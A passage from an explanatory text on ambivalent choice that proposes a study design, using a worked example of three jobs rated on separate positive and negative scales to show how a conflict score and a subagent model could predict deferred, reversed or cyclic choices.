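The longitudinal studies followed attitudes to one topic at a time, and the experiments on gambles and headsets recorded choices without measuring ambivalence first. A study combining the two would measure people's reactions to particular options, then predict which choices between those options they will reverse, put off or make in a cycle.

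Suppose a woman rates three jobs from 0 to 5 on separate positive and negative scales:

| Job | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Museum | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Archive | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If a job's value is the difference between its ratings, all three are equally good, so a noise model with errors of constant size predicts that she will be equally undecided about every pair. But sales is rated 3 points higher than the archive on both the positive and negative scales, while the museum is rated only 1 point higher on both. Putting these differences into the Griffin formula gives a conflict score of 3 for sales against the archive and 1 for the museum against the archive.

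If either reaction can veto a choice, we would expect her to put off the sales decision more often, and a small pay rise should be less likely to settle it. If an eager part and a cautious part take turns, we would expect her choices to change together, so that she takes the job with the higher positive rating in every pair on eager days and the job with the lower negative rating on cautious days. Independent errors wouldn't produce this pattern, although a change of mood could.

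These ratings can't predict a cycle from a majority vote, because two parts that disagree can only tie. To predict cycles, the researcher would need at least three separate ratings, such as pay, hours and interest.

*The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* (2025) distinguishes ambivalence, which is conflict before a decision, from dissonance, which is conflict after it. To measure ambivalence, the researcher should therefore collect the ratings before any choices, and ask about felt conflict while both jobs are on the screen, before the woman chooses. Since the question might itself make people feel torn, half the participants should choose without being asked about conflict.

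The researcher would also need to repeat the ratings to check their reliability, and to ask how much people know about each job. If the conflict score didn't improve predictions of reversal and deferral after adjusting for the jobs' overall value and people's knowledge of them, there would be no reason to prefer the subagent model.
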